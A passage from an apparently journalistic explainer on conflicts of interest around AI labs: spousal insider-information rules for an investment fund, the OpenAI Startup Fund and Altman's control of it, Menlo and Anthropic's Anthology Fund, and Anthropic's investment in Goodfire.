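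Investment advisers must have written policies to prevent the misuse of secret information. A fund whose manager is married to a senior employee of a company it invests in would normally need strict policies, such as a list of shares it may not trade at certain times. SEC rules presume that spouses owe each other a duty of confidence about such information, so trading on a spouse's secret can be illegal even if the spouse never meant to share it. Neither Situational Awareness nor Anthropic responded when Fortune asked for comment before the wedding.

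### Start-up funds linked to a lab

Labs have also lent their names to funds that invest in startups. OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in 2021 with money from Microsoft and other partners, and the fund grew to $175 million. OpenAI promised the startups early access to its new systems, help from its staff and discounted computing. Early investments included Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

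For the fund's first few years, Altman legally owned the company that controlled it. OpenAI called this a temporary arrangement and said he had no financial interest in the fund. Helen Toner later said he had not told the board about his ownership. In 2024 he transferred control to Ian Hathaway, a partner who had been running the fund's investments.

Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that owns Anthropic shares, started the Anthology Fund with Anthropic in July 2024. Menlo supplies the money, which was $100 million at the start. Anthropic gives each startup in the fund $25,000 of credit to use Anthropic's models, meetings with Anthropic staff, and the chance to present to them.

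A founder in either programme gets closer to a lab than an ordinary customer, but gets no shares in it and no say in its decisions. The lab learns which uses of its models are worth paying for, and may later offer them itself. OpenAI now sells a coding assistant that competes with Cursor. A startup might still accept that risk, since knowing about a model a month early can matter a lot to a company with a year's cash left.

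Investments of this kind can also create ties between rivals. In April 2025 Anthropic joined a $50 million funding round for Goodfire, led by Menlo. Goodfire now studies OpenAI's models from inside OpenAI. Anthropic's stake is probably too small to give it any control, but it could matter if Goodfire gives investors detailed reports on its work. Neither OpenAI nor Goodfire appears to have explained publicly what those investors can see.
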